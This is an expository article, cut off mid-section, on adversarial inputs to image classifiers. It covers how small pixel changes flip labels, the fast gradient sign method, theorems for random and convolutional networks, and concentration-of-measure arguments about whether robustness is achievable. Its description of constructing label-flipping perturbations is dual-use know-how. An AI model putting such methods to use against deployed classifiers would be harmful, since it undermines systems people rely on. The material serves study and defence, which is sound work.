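# Adversarial inputs to image classifiers: why small pixel changes flip labels, and how consistency within pixel ranges is specified and checked

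## Images as lists of pixel values, and what counts as an adversarial input

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "school bus" or the digit 7. Since 2013 researchers have known that someone with access to a classifier can alter a correctly labelled picture so slightly that no viewer notices, yet the classifier returns a different label. The altered picture is called an *adversarial input* (most papers write "adversarial example"). Researchers still disagree about why such inputs exist. A second, more practical line of work studies how to specify that a label must stay the same under small pixel changes, and how to prove that it does. Both are related to numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies how small errors in data or arithmetic affect a computed result.

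### From pixel values to a label

A grey-scale image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white, the 256 values that 8 bits can hold. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Classifiers often divide these numbers by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and one grey level becomes a step of about 0.004. Listed row by row, the values form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per value. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, measure 28 by 28 pixels and so have 784 dimensions. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, another test collection, have 3,072. Many points in the space are not valid images because some of their values fall outside the allowed range, so programs that alter images clip such values back into the range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019)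 includes this step in its account of how attacks work.

The classifier is a function on this space that computes a *score* (or logit) for each class and returns the class with the largest score. The *margin* of the chosen class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. As the image changes, the label flips when the margin of the original class drops below zero. The *decision boundary* is the set of points where the two highest scores are equal.

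Published results mostly give confidences instead of scores. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum over all classes. This yields positive numbers that add up to 1 and keeps the classes in the same order. A difference between scores becomes a ratio between confidences, so a margin of 5 means the top class has about 150 times the confidence of the second.

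Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their scores in layers. A typical layer multiplies the list of numbers x from the previous layer by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero, giving max(0, Wx + b). The replacement step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The last layer omits this step, and its results are the scores. Training adjusts W and b in every layer until the scores come out right on a large collection of labelled images.

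Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and a network has one layer of two units, max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = 0.7 and max(0, 2x₂ − x₁) = 0.4. The score of class A is the first unit's value, 0.7, and the score of class B is the second unit's value plus 0.2, or 0.6. The label is therefore A, with a margin of 0.1. As long as both units stay above zero, the margin equals 3x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2. A *gradient* lists how fast a quantity changes per unit of change in each input, so the gradient of this margin is (3, −3). Brightening both pixels by 0.02 leaves the margin unchanged. Darkening the first by 0.02 and brightening the second by 0.02, about five grey levels each, lowers the margin by 0.12 to −0.02, which changes the label to B.

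For a real network, the gradient has one entry for each value in the image. Standard software computes all these entries in one backward pass through the layers, the same procedure used in training.

### Measuring the size of a change

The size of a change is commonly measured in three ways. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value, its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and its ℓ0 size is the number of pixels changed. One change can be larger than another by one measure but smaller by a different one. The flip in the two-pixel image had an ℓ∞ size of 0.02, an ℓ2 size of 0.028 and an ℓ0 size of 2. Darkening only the first pixel by 0.04 brings the margin to the same −0.02, but the sizes are 0.04, 0.04 and 1, so this change is larger by the first two measures and smaller by the third. The gap between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes widens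 as more pixels change by the same amount. Moving all 784 values of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.28.

Most papers limit either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ size of the change, according to Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The limit is written ε (epsilon). These measures don't track what a viewer sees. Sliding a photograph one pixel to the left hardly alters its look, but if the photograph has a sharp edge between black and white, the ℓ∞ size of the shift can be close to 1, the largest possible.

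### The discovery, 2004 to 2014

Attacks on trained classifiers predate the results on images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Security researchers built a field on this work, which deep learning researchers at the time largely overlooked.

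In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image and a wrong label of their choice and looked for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 size, that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Because the exact answer is generally too hard to compute, they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty that shrinks as the network's confidence in the wrong label grows. They adjusted the weight until the label just flipped. The search succeeded for every image on every network they tried. AlexNet, an object-recognition network from 2012, labelled several quite different photographs "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 per value (as a root mean square), which is less than two grey levels. Networks with a different design or different training images also mislabelled many of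 the altered images.

This was strange because the same networks were accurate on new photographs. Researchers had assumed that a network that does well on new pictures also does well on slightly altered versions of each picture.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) arrived at a similar method from the security side in the same year, 2013 (the online copy is later). They reversed the problem by fixing a limit on the change and pushing the score as far past the decision boundary as that limit allowed, because a defender can undo an attack that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold a little. As an illustration, they trained a linear classifier on 100 digits to tell 3s from 7s, then followed the gradient from a correctly labelled 3. The limit was 5,000 grey levels summed over all pixels (another measure, the ℓ1 size).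 That averages about six levels per pixel, but the change did not have to be spread evenly, and they were not trying to make it invisible. The attack reliably produced an image that was labelled 7 but only weakly resembled one. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

The field's best-known example is a picture of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper replaced the slow search with a single step computed from the gradient and tried it on GoogLeNet, a Google network for object recognition. The label changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, figures repeated in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Confidences add up to 100%, so no other label can have had more than 0.7%. "Gibbon"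 must therefore have led by a margin of about 5 or more in raw score, which put the altered image well beyond the boundary.

In the panda-to-gibbon example, no input value changed by more than ε = 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues equate this with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers, which suggests an input scale about twice as wide as 0 to 1. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that they changed the 32-bit numbers fed to the network by too little to alter the 8-bit picture. If that is right, saving the altered image as an ordinary image file would restore the "panda" label. But the change is close to one full grey level, so the outcome presumably depends on the exact scaling and rounding.

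Newer networks are still vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a range of designs and found such inputs both for models built to be more robust and for models that were not.

### Three definitions that usually agree

Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives image x, and let c(x) be the image's true class. If f(x) = c(x), an adversarial input for x is a valid image x′ that differs from x by at most ε and has f(x′) ≠ f(x). The definition is incomplete without a measure of the difference and a value for ε. It requires only that x′ exist. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that x′ may exist even where finding it is computationally infeasible, so a failed attack does not show that an image has no adversarial input.

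Other papers define adversarial inputs differently, and Diochnos and colleagues sort them by what each compares the new label f(x′) with. Some, including Szegedy's, compare it with f(x), the classifier's label for the original image, and count any *prediction change*. Others compare it with c(x′), the true class of the new image, and count x′ if the two differ, meaning that x′ is in the classifier's *error region*. A third group compares it with c(x), the true class of the original image, because they treat x′ as a *corrupted instance* of x and expect the classifier to recover the class of x.

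If the classifier labels the original correctly and the change does not alter the true class, then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so the three definitions coincide. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice. The definitions differ when either condition fails.

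| Case | Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correct, true class unchanged, label flips | yes | yes | yes |
| Original misclassified, nothing altered | no | yes | yes |
| Original misclassified, true class unchanged, small change corrects the label | yes | no | no |
| Ideal classifier, true class changes and the label follows | yes | no | yes |
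| Original correct, true class changes, label stays | no | yes | no |

If a classifier labels an unmodified image of a cat "dog," the image counts against the classifier under the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions, even though no pixel has changed. It does not under the prediction-change definition, but a small pixel change that turns "dog" into "cat" then counts as a successful attack, even though it corrects a mistake. Requiring the classifier to label the original image correctly, f(x) = c(x), excludes both cases.

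A classifier that is right about every possible image has no error region, so it has no adversarial inputs under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions it may have many, wherever a permitted change moves an image across a true border between classes. It seems unreasonable to call those inputs failures, which is partly why Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default.

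They also show that changing a classifier's prediction can take many more changes to the input than causing an error. In their test case, an input is a random string of bits, and the true answer is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule needs 2 bits and the learned rule needs 20. An adversary must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, but at most 3 on average to cause an error. Setting the true rule's 2 bits to 1 makes "yes" the right answer, while the learned rule usually still returns "no" because some of its 20 bits are 0. Measuring robustness by prediction change therefore overstates it by a factor of more than three.

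The error-region definition is hard to apply to photographs because c(x′) is whatever a person would call the picture, and nobody can show a person every picture within ε of a given one. Comparing f(x′) with f(x) requires only the classifier. The workable approach is therefore to start from correctly labelled images, keep ε small enough that the true class should not change, and check whether the classifier's label changes.

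### Noise, blur and unfamiliar images

Random noise is much less effective at flipping labels than changes chosen by a search. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, using two small networks. Changes chosen by the search, averaging 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, made the networks get every digit wrong. Gaussian noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors on either network, and noise of strength 0.3 caused errors on 5% or fewer of the digits. Even at strength 1, the full range from black to white, 51% of the digits kept their correct label, though a human could hardly read them. Noise raises the margin at some pixels and lowers it at others, and these effects mostly cancel.

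Blur, bad lighting and rotation differ from adversarial changes because they cause errors without anyone trying to fool the classifier. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis, calls both kinds of change "perturbations" but separates them by whether they come from the environment, imperfect image capture, or an effort to fool the system. *Uncertainty in AI* (2023) shows errors by ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, which labeled an upside-down teddy bear a "cowboy hat" and a cat behind an image filter a "bucket". These few examples don't show how often such errors occur. Turning an image upside down is also a large change in pixel terms, since it can replace nearly every value. A rotated snail labeled "chocolate syrup" fails the definition of an adversarial input for another reason, which is that the network had already mislabeled it a "rhinoceros beetle"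 before the rotation.

The remaining case is images of nothing in particular, which some authors call fooling images and Goodfellow and colleagues call rubbish-class inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. For 98.35% of the images, the network gave more than half its confidence to one of the ten digits, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. As they argue, such errors may well share a cause with adversarial inputs. But noise has no correct label, so proving that labels hold within ε of real photographs does not prevent a network from confidently labeling noise as a "5".

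## How many tiny pixel changes add up to a changed label

Random noise leaves most labels unchanged, while a weaker but carefully chosen change flips them. This is mostly because a label depends on a sum over all the pixels, and small contributions to that sum cancel when their signs differ and accumulate when their signs match. This explanation is exact for a linear classifier, and it applies to neural networks to the extent that their scores change at a steady rate over small distances.

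### The sum for a linear classifier

Take a classifier with two classes and d pixel values, and write its margin as w·x + b, where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. Adding a small amount ηᵢ to each pixel changes the margin by w₁η₁ + … + w_dη_d, whatever the image shows. If no pixel may move by more than ε, pixel i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. It does so by moving the full ε, in the direction of its weight's sign to raise the margin and in the opposite direction to lower it. All the pixels can do this at once, so the largest possible shift is

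ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Goodfellow and colleagues write the same quantity as ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately and doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the sum gains a term with every pixel. No permitted change can shift the score by more than this sum, so a linear classifier keeps its label for every image within ε whenever the margin exceeds the sum.

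Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, the margin is 0.8, and ε is 0.03, or just under eight grey levels. The chosen change lowers the margin by 0.03 × 0.05 × 784 = 1.176, from 0.8 to −0.376, so the label flips. The image's *critical ε*, the largest limit at which its label still holds, is 0.8 divided by 39.2 (the sum of the weights' sizes), or about 0.020.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.03, every pixel still contributes 0.0015, but the signs are random and the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.0015 × √784 = 0.042, so the margin of 0.8 is 19 standard deviations away. To flip the label, at least 659 of the 784 tosses would have to go in the harmful direction, compared with an average of 392. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the probability below 1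 in 10⁷⁸.

The chosen shift is 28 times the standard deviation of the random one, and 28 is the square root of 784. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so the ratio for that image is about 388.

The most damaging change depends on how the size of a change is measured, and Zhao (2026) gives the general rule in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Under an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging change moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, and the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the Euclidean length of w. In the example, this distance is 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57. Because the weights all have the same size, this again means moving every pixel by 0.020. Flipping the label is harder for an attacker who may change only a few pixels. Even moving a pixel from black to white shifts the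 margin by just 0.05, so the flip takes at least 17 pixels.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that every pixel can change in the required direction, but a black pixel cannot get darker. If all 784 pixels were pure black or white and half the required changes fell outside the valid range, the shift would be only 0.588, too small to change the label.

It also assumes that the weights are equal in size. In general, the ratio of the chosen shift to the random one is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the Euclidean length of w. This ratio equals √d only when all the weights are equal in size. It is about 0.8√d for weights drawn from a normal distribution, and 1 when only one weight is nonzero.

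How the margin and the weights scale with the number of pixels matters more. If we enlarge the example image to 56 by 56 by replacing each pixel with four copies, and divide every weight by four, the margin is still 0.8, the weights' sizes still sum to 39.2, and the critical ε is still 0.020. Only the random shift changes, halving to 0.021. The ratio doubles to 56 because noise is weaker, and the attack is no stronger. Extra pixels make a classifier easier to attack only if they reduce the margin relative to the sum of the weights' sizes.

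The example's margin of 0.8 is small by that standard. If every pixel lies 0.4 above or below mid-grey, and b makes the margin of a plain grey image zero, then an image whose pixels all agreed with the signs of their weights would have a margin of 0.4 × 39.2, or about 15.7. An image unrelated to the weights would typically have a margin of about 0.56 in either direction, because its contributions would mostly cancel. The example's margin is much closer to this chance level. If margins stay near it, they grow only with √d while the sum of absolute weights grows with d, so the critical ε shrinks as 1/√d. For the 224 by 224 colour image it would be about 0.001, a quarter of a grey level.

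### Measurements of the square-root gap

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that a linear classifier's robustness to random changes is √d times its adversarial robustness, up to constants, and then measured the gap. They defined adversarial robustness as the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary. Random robustness is the largest radius at which random changes of that length flip the label no more than a set share of the time. The constants depend on that share. At 1%, the share used in their experiments, random robustness is between roughly 0.3√d and 1.07√d times adversarial robustness.

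The normal distribution gives a sharper estimate. In many dimensions, the component of a random change that points towards the boundary is nearly normally distributed, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The ratio should therefore be close to √d / 2.33. The table compares this estimate with the measurements for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier whose boundary is flat in the linear form and curved in the polynomial forms.

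| Task | Boundary | Chosen change | Random change | Ratio | √d / 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | flat | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | |
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car | flat | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car | quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car | cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | |

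The flat boundaries match the estimate to within the rounding of the published figures. The curved ones come close, although the theorem does not cover them. All the images have a Euclidean length of 1, so the chosen change for an aeroplane or car is 3% or 4% of the image's length.

Fawzi and colleagues also offer a reason why margins are small. If the two classes are equally common, b is zero, and a linear classifier makes no mistakes, then the average distance from an image to the boundary cannot exceed half the distance between the two classes' average images. Photographs of cars differ so much in position, colour and background that their average is close to the average photograph of an aeroplane. Half the distance between those averages was 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the digits.

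They conclude that small changes flip labels because the classifier is too inflexible for its task, not because it is linear as such. They illustrate this with small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the vertical ones are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can label every image correctly, but only by using the brightness, so a barely visible change in brightness flips its label. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line. In 2 by 2 images, flipping its label takes a change of length 0.71, however small the difference in brightness between the two classes.

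On real images, the benefit of flexibility was uneven. The most flexible classifier tested, a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel, withstood changes of 0.32 on the digits, four times as much as the linear classifier. On the photographs the figure was only 0.06, even though the nearest image of the opposite class was 0.39 away on average.

### The fast gradient sign method

Near a given image, a neural network's gradient plays the role that the weights play in a linear classifier. For a small change η, the margin changes by approximately the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient entry times the change to that pixel. Under this approximation, the most damaging change within the limit moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its gradient entry. A change of this kind flipped the label in the previous section's two-pixel network, where the approximation was exact because both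 units stayed above zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the *fast gradient sign method*. They took the gradient of the training loss, which rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. The altered image is x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss), which takes one backward pass to compute. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also describes a variant, the fast gradient value method, which keeps the gradient's proportions instead of using only its sign.

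For a two-class linear classifier, the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They justify this large ε by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still easily read the altered digits. The pattern of added and subtracted grey did not look related to 3s or 7s. On all ten digits, a linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images, and a maxout neural network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

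The panda picture shows how little each pixel has to contribute. The confidences imply that the panda's margin over the gibbon fell by at least 5.2. GoogLeNet takes 150,528 input values, and each could change by 0.007. If the network behaved linearly over that distance, an average gradient entry of 0.005 would account for the whole fall, which means that changing one input value by a full unit would move the margin by 0.005 on average.

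Random changes cancel, so training a network on noisy images should do little to protect it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a maxout network. After training on images with random changes of up to ε per pixel, the network still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign images with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The same kind of network trained on a mixture of original and gradient-sign images misclassified 17.9%.

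Results on larger photographs show the limits of the straight-line approximation. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method produces error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32 grey levels. If margins fell in proportion to ε, they would fall sixteen times as far over this range, and few images should keep their labels. But the error rate hardly changes, so the gradient at the original image is probably a poor guide to how the classifier behaves 32 grey levels away.

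### Proofs for random networks

An untrained network's weights are random, which makes it possible to prove that one gradient step is enough to change the label. The proofs deal with networks that have a single output whose sign is the label, so the size of the output serves as the margin. Daniely and Shacham began this line of work in 2020 with ReLU networks whose layers get narrower and are fully connected, meaning that every unit reads every value from the layer before.

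In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) explain why such a step works. They scale the image so that its Euclidean length ‖x‖ is √d, which makes a typical pixel value about 1. The size of the output and the length of the gradient are then usually around 1 too, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of length around 1 therefore carries the output past zero, even though the step is only about 1/√d as long as the image. The output starts out small because the image's contributions cancel, as they did above for an image unrelated to the weights, whereas the contributions of the gradient step all have the same sign.

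Bubeck and colleagues add that, for ReLU networks of this kind, a step in a single direction computed from the weights alone would change the label of any given image with high probability.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to networks with more layers, under a mild condition on their widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed that condition. All of these networks were fully connected, whereas image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

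*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial inputs also exist in random convolutional networks, including those with ReLU. The proof uses a geometric fact about rotations and doesn't provide a way to find the inputs. The next section covers related geometric arguments that apply to every possible classifier. Montanari and Wu point out that such arguments explain why adversarial inputs are common but not why a single gradient step finds them.

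Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied the missing step for convolutional networks in February 2026. With probability at least 0.95 over the random weights, one gradient step flips the label at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, provided most of the input values are not close to zero. Apart from constant factors this is the shortest distance possible, since even a random linear classifier usually requires a change that long. The proof rests on three lemmas, each true with high probability:

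1. The output at x is at most some constant a in size.
2. The gradient at x has length at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The second and third lemmas together imply that the gradient has length at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. The output started at a or lower, so it ends at −a/3 or lower and its sign flips. A slightly longer calculation gives the same bound for a single straight step. With a = C = 1, for example, a step of length 2 takes the output from at most 1 to at most −1/3, however many pixels the image has.

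The lemmas also explain the theorem's limits. To prove the second, Daniely and Mehalel bound how much the gradient can shrink in each layer. For common activation functions (functions, such as ReLU, that a layer applies to each of its sums), their lower bound on the gradient's squared length falls at least tenfold per layer, so they have to hold the number of layers constant. The third lemma uses the activation function's second derivative, which ReLU lacks at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Their theorem therefore covers smoothed versions of ReLU, and they only conjecture the result for ReLU itself. They also require that layers do not widen much from one to the next.

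The theorem also excludes ordinary photographs, because it requires the number of channels (values stored at each position) to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, including in the input. A colour photograph has three channels, but for 224 by 224 positions the proof's probability bound only becomes meaningful above roughly 2,300. The theorem does not establish that the mechanism operates in much smaller networks, but it may well do so, since constants in proofs of this kind are usually far from the best possible.

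### How much carries over to trained networks

Trained networks are the ones whose labels matter in practice, but they are neither linear nor random, and fewer theorems cover them. Daniely mentions two results, by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, that prove adversarial inputs exist for trained networks with two layers.

The measured distances are about the size that the theorems for random networks suggest. Fawzi and colleagues report that VGG-16 and VGG-19, two deep networks trained on ImageNet, change their labels after changes averaging 0.003 of the image's length. With d = 150,528 input values, 1/√d is 0.0026. Their linear classifiers flipped at about twice 1/√d on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the classifiers and tasks differed as well as the number of pixels.

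A direct test contradicted Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. The scores of a ReLU network are exactly linear in the pixels until some unit switches between zero and a positive value, so the space of images divides into regions, each with its own linear formula. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the borders of these regions along the straight line from an image to its gradient-sign version. The two images lay in different regions, and the line crossed more borders than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

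The border crossings do falsify the strict version, in which one linear formula covers both images. But a gradient step can succeed as long as the slope stays roughly the same along the way. In the random ReLU networks of Bubeck and colleagues, a step of length 1 switches many units, but these are only about one in √d of the total, so the overall slope hardly changes. Whether trained networks are similar depends on how much the slope changes at the borders, which a count of borders does not measure. The first-order argument also does not explain why there should be more borders in the direction of the attack.

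Adversarial training is harder to reconcile with the idea that a network built from nearly linear parts must be vulnerable. It cut the maxout network's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% without changing the kind of units in the network. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves observe that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays flat around each training image, which a linear classifier cannot do. But Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained to resist a single step still fail against attacks that take several steps and recompute the gradient each time. In those networks, the gradient at the original image no longer points toward the boundary, so the third lemma presumably fails, yet adversarial inputs remain nearby. Being nearly linear makes adversarial inputs easy to find, but they can exist without it.

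The arithmetic also assumes that the margin is small compared with the gradient. In random networks, cancellation makes it small. Training should align a network with its images and so enlarge the margin, but the first-order argument does not explain why the margin remains so small after training. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes the linear explanation and attributes adversarial examples to the angle at which the decision boundary passes the data.

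Linearity alone also cannot explain why a change computed for one network often fools another, though Goodfellow and colleagues say their account explains this. Two networks with independently drawn random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a step that flips the label of one moves the output of the other about as little as random noise would. For a change to carry over, the two gradients must have something in common, which they can only have acquired in training.

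## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial inputs unavoidable

The proofs in the previous section concern linear classifiers and networks with random weights. A more general argument covers every classifier, regardless of its design or training. Its mathematics is sound, but it applies to photographs only if those of one class spread out over enough of the space of possible images, and measurements from 2026 suggest that they don't. According to this argument, almost all of a space with thousands of dimensions lies near a boundary, so any division of the space into classes leaves most images close to a different label.

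### Concentration of measure

The possible images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 form an n-dimensional cube. Suppose a cut divides this cube where the average brightness is one half, and we pick an image by choosing each pixel value uniformly at random. The image's signed distance from the cut is the sum of its pixel values' deviations from one half, divided by √n. The deviations mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only as √n, and the signed distance has a standard deviation of 0.29 for any n. The cube's diagonal has length √n, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so nearly every image is very close to the cut relative to the size of the cube.

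In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space, whatever the set's shape. This is called *concentration of measure*. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from such a set. For the unit cube with Euclidean distance, α(ε) is at most exp(−πε²) in any number of dimensions. At ε = 2, this bound is 3.5 parts in a million. Changing each of an image's 150,528 values by 0.005, little more than one grey level, moves the image that far.

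Spheres behave similarly. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, extending a hemisphere by 0.1 past the equator covers another 5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the same extension leaves less than one part in seven million of the surface uncovered.

### The argument, premise by premise

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) turn this fact into a theorem about classifiers:

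1. The images of a class follow a probability density on the cube, and this density never exceeds a ceiling U. (A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, the lowest possible value.)
2. The classifier labels every point of the cube, and the region it assigns to the class fills at most half of the cube. At most one class can break this condition.
3. Everything outside that region therefore fills at least half of the cube. By concentration of measure, the points farther than ε from it make up at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume.
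4. An image of the class is safe only if it is one of these points. Because the density never exceeds U, the probability of this is at most U times their volume.

With probability at least 1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε), a random image of the class is therefore either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial input. (The published statement has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct using the proof.) The bound does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, so even a perfect classifier is vulnerable if the premises hold.

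The theorem's guarantee weakens as U grows. At ε = 2, it guarantees that at least 72% of images are vulnerable if U is one million, but it guarantees nothing if U is ten million, and U can be far larger than that in thousands of dimensions. If every pixel in a class stays within one half of its range, the class fills 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the CIFAR-10 cube, and U is at least about 10⁹²⁵. The guarantee then begins only at ε ≈ 26, which is equivalent to a change of 0.47 at every pixel, nearly enough to turn any picture plain grey.

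The result also depends on how we measure the change. Pixel ranges limit its ℓ∞ size. The bound for ℓ∞ has the same form, but it is very weak when ε is well below 1, and only those values are of interest. Shafahi and colleagues show that this weakness is not a defect of the proof. Suppose two classes differ only in whether one particular pixel is darker than mid-grey. A classifier that reads this pixel is vulnerable only where the pixel is within ε of mid-grey, however many other pixels there are. The attacker can do more when the limit is on the number of changed pixels. With U = 1 and 3,072 values, changing 200 of them is enough for the attack to succeed on all but about four images in a million.

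Shafahi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that dimension matters by itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a square block, as was done for a linear classifier in the previous section. They prove that the best achievable robustness, measured per pixel, stays the same, because U rises just fast enough to offset the extra dimensions. Networks with ordinary training still became easier to fool as the digits grew, so the training must be at fault. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 56 by 56, although both have about 3,100 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues suggest this is because photographs vary more within a class and so have a lower U.

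### Theorems that start from existing errors

A related group of theorems assumes that the classifier makes some errors and bounds how far other points can be from them. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data in which every point lies on one of two spheres with a common centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3 according to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019). If a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from other points to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the sphere lies close to any equator, and a cap that holds 1% of it begins only about 0.042 from the equator. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about 0.042, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate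 to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error.

This theorem does not limit a classifier that makes no errors. For example, a classifier that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre has a boundary 0.15 away from every point of both spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for such data, but notes that Gilmer and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust there as the dimension grew. In this example the geometry permits a robust boundary, and the difficulty is in learning it.

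*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to any space where the distribution of the data concentrates. If a classifier has a constant error rate, such as 1 in 100, an adversary can push a typical input into the error region with a small change. For images spread evenly over the cube, the inequality used by Shafahi and colleagues shows that half of all images lie within 0.93 of an error region that fills 1% of the cube, and 99% lie within 1.86. These distances hold for any number of pixels.

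This version needs no density ceiling, but it requires real images to concentrate in the same way as points on a sphere or in a cube. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimate the concentration of image datasets in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, because it limits how robust any model with a given error rate can be. Such estimates exist for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are small, so they don't show how concentration changes with resolution.

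### Classes that fill almost no volume

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. They scale images to lie in a ball of radius 1 and measure the size of changes in the ℓ2 norm. If some classifier errs on at most a share δ of images even after the worst change of size up to ε, then at least one class must have 1 − δ of its probability inside a set of volume at most C exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. They call such a class concentrated, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it *localized*, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

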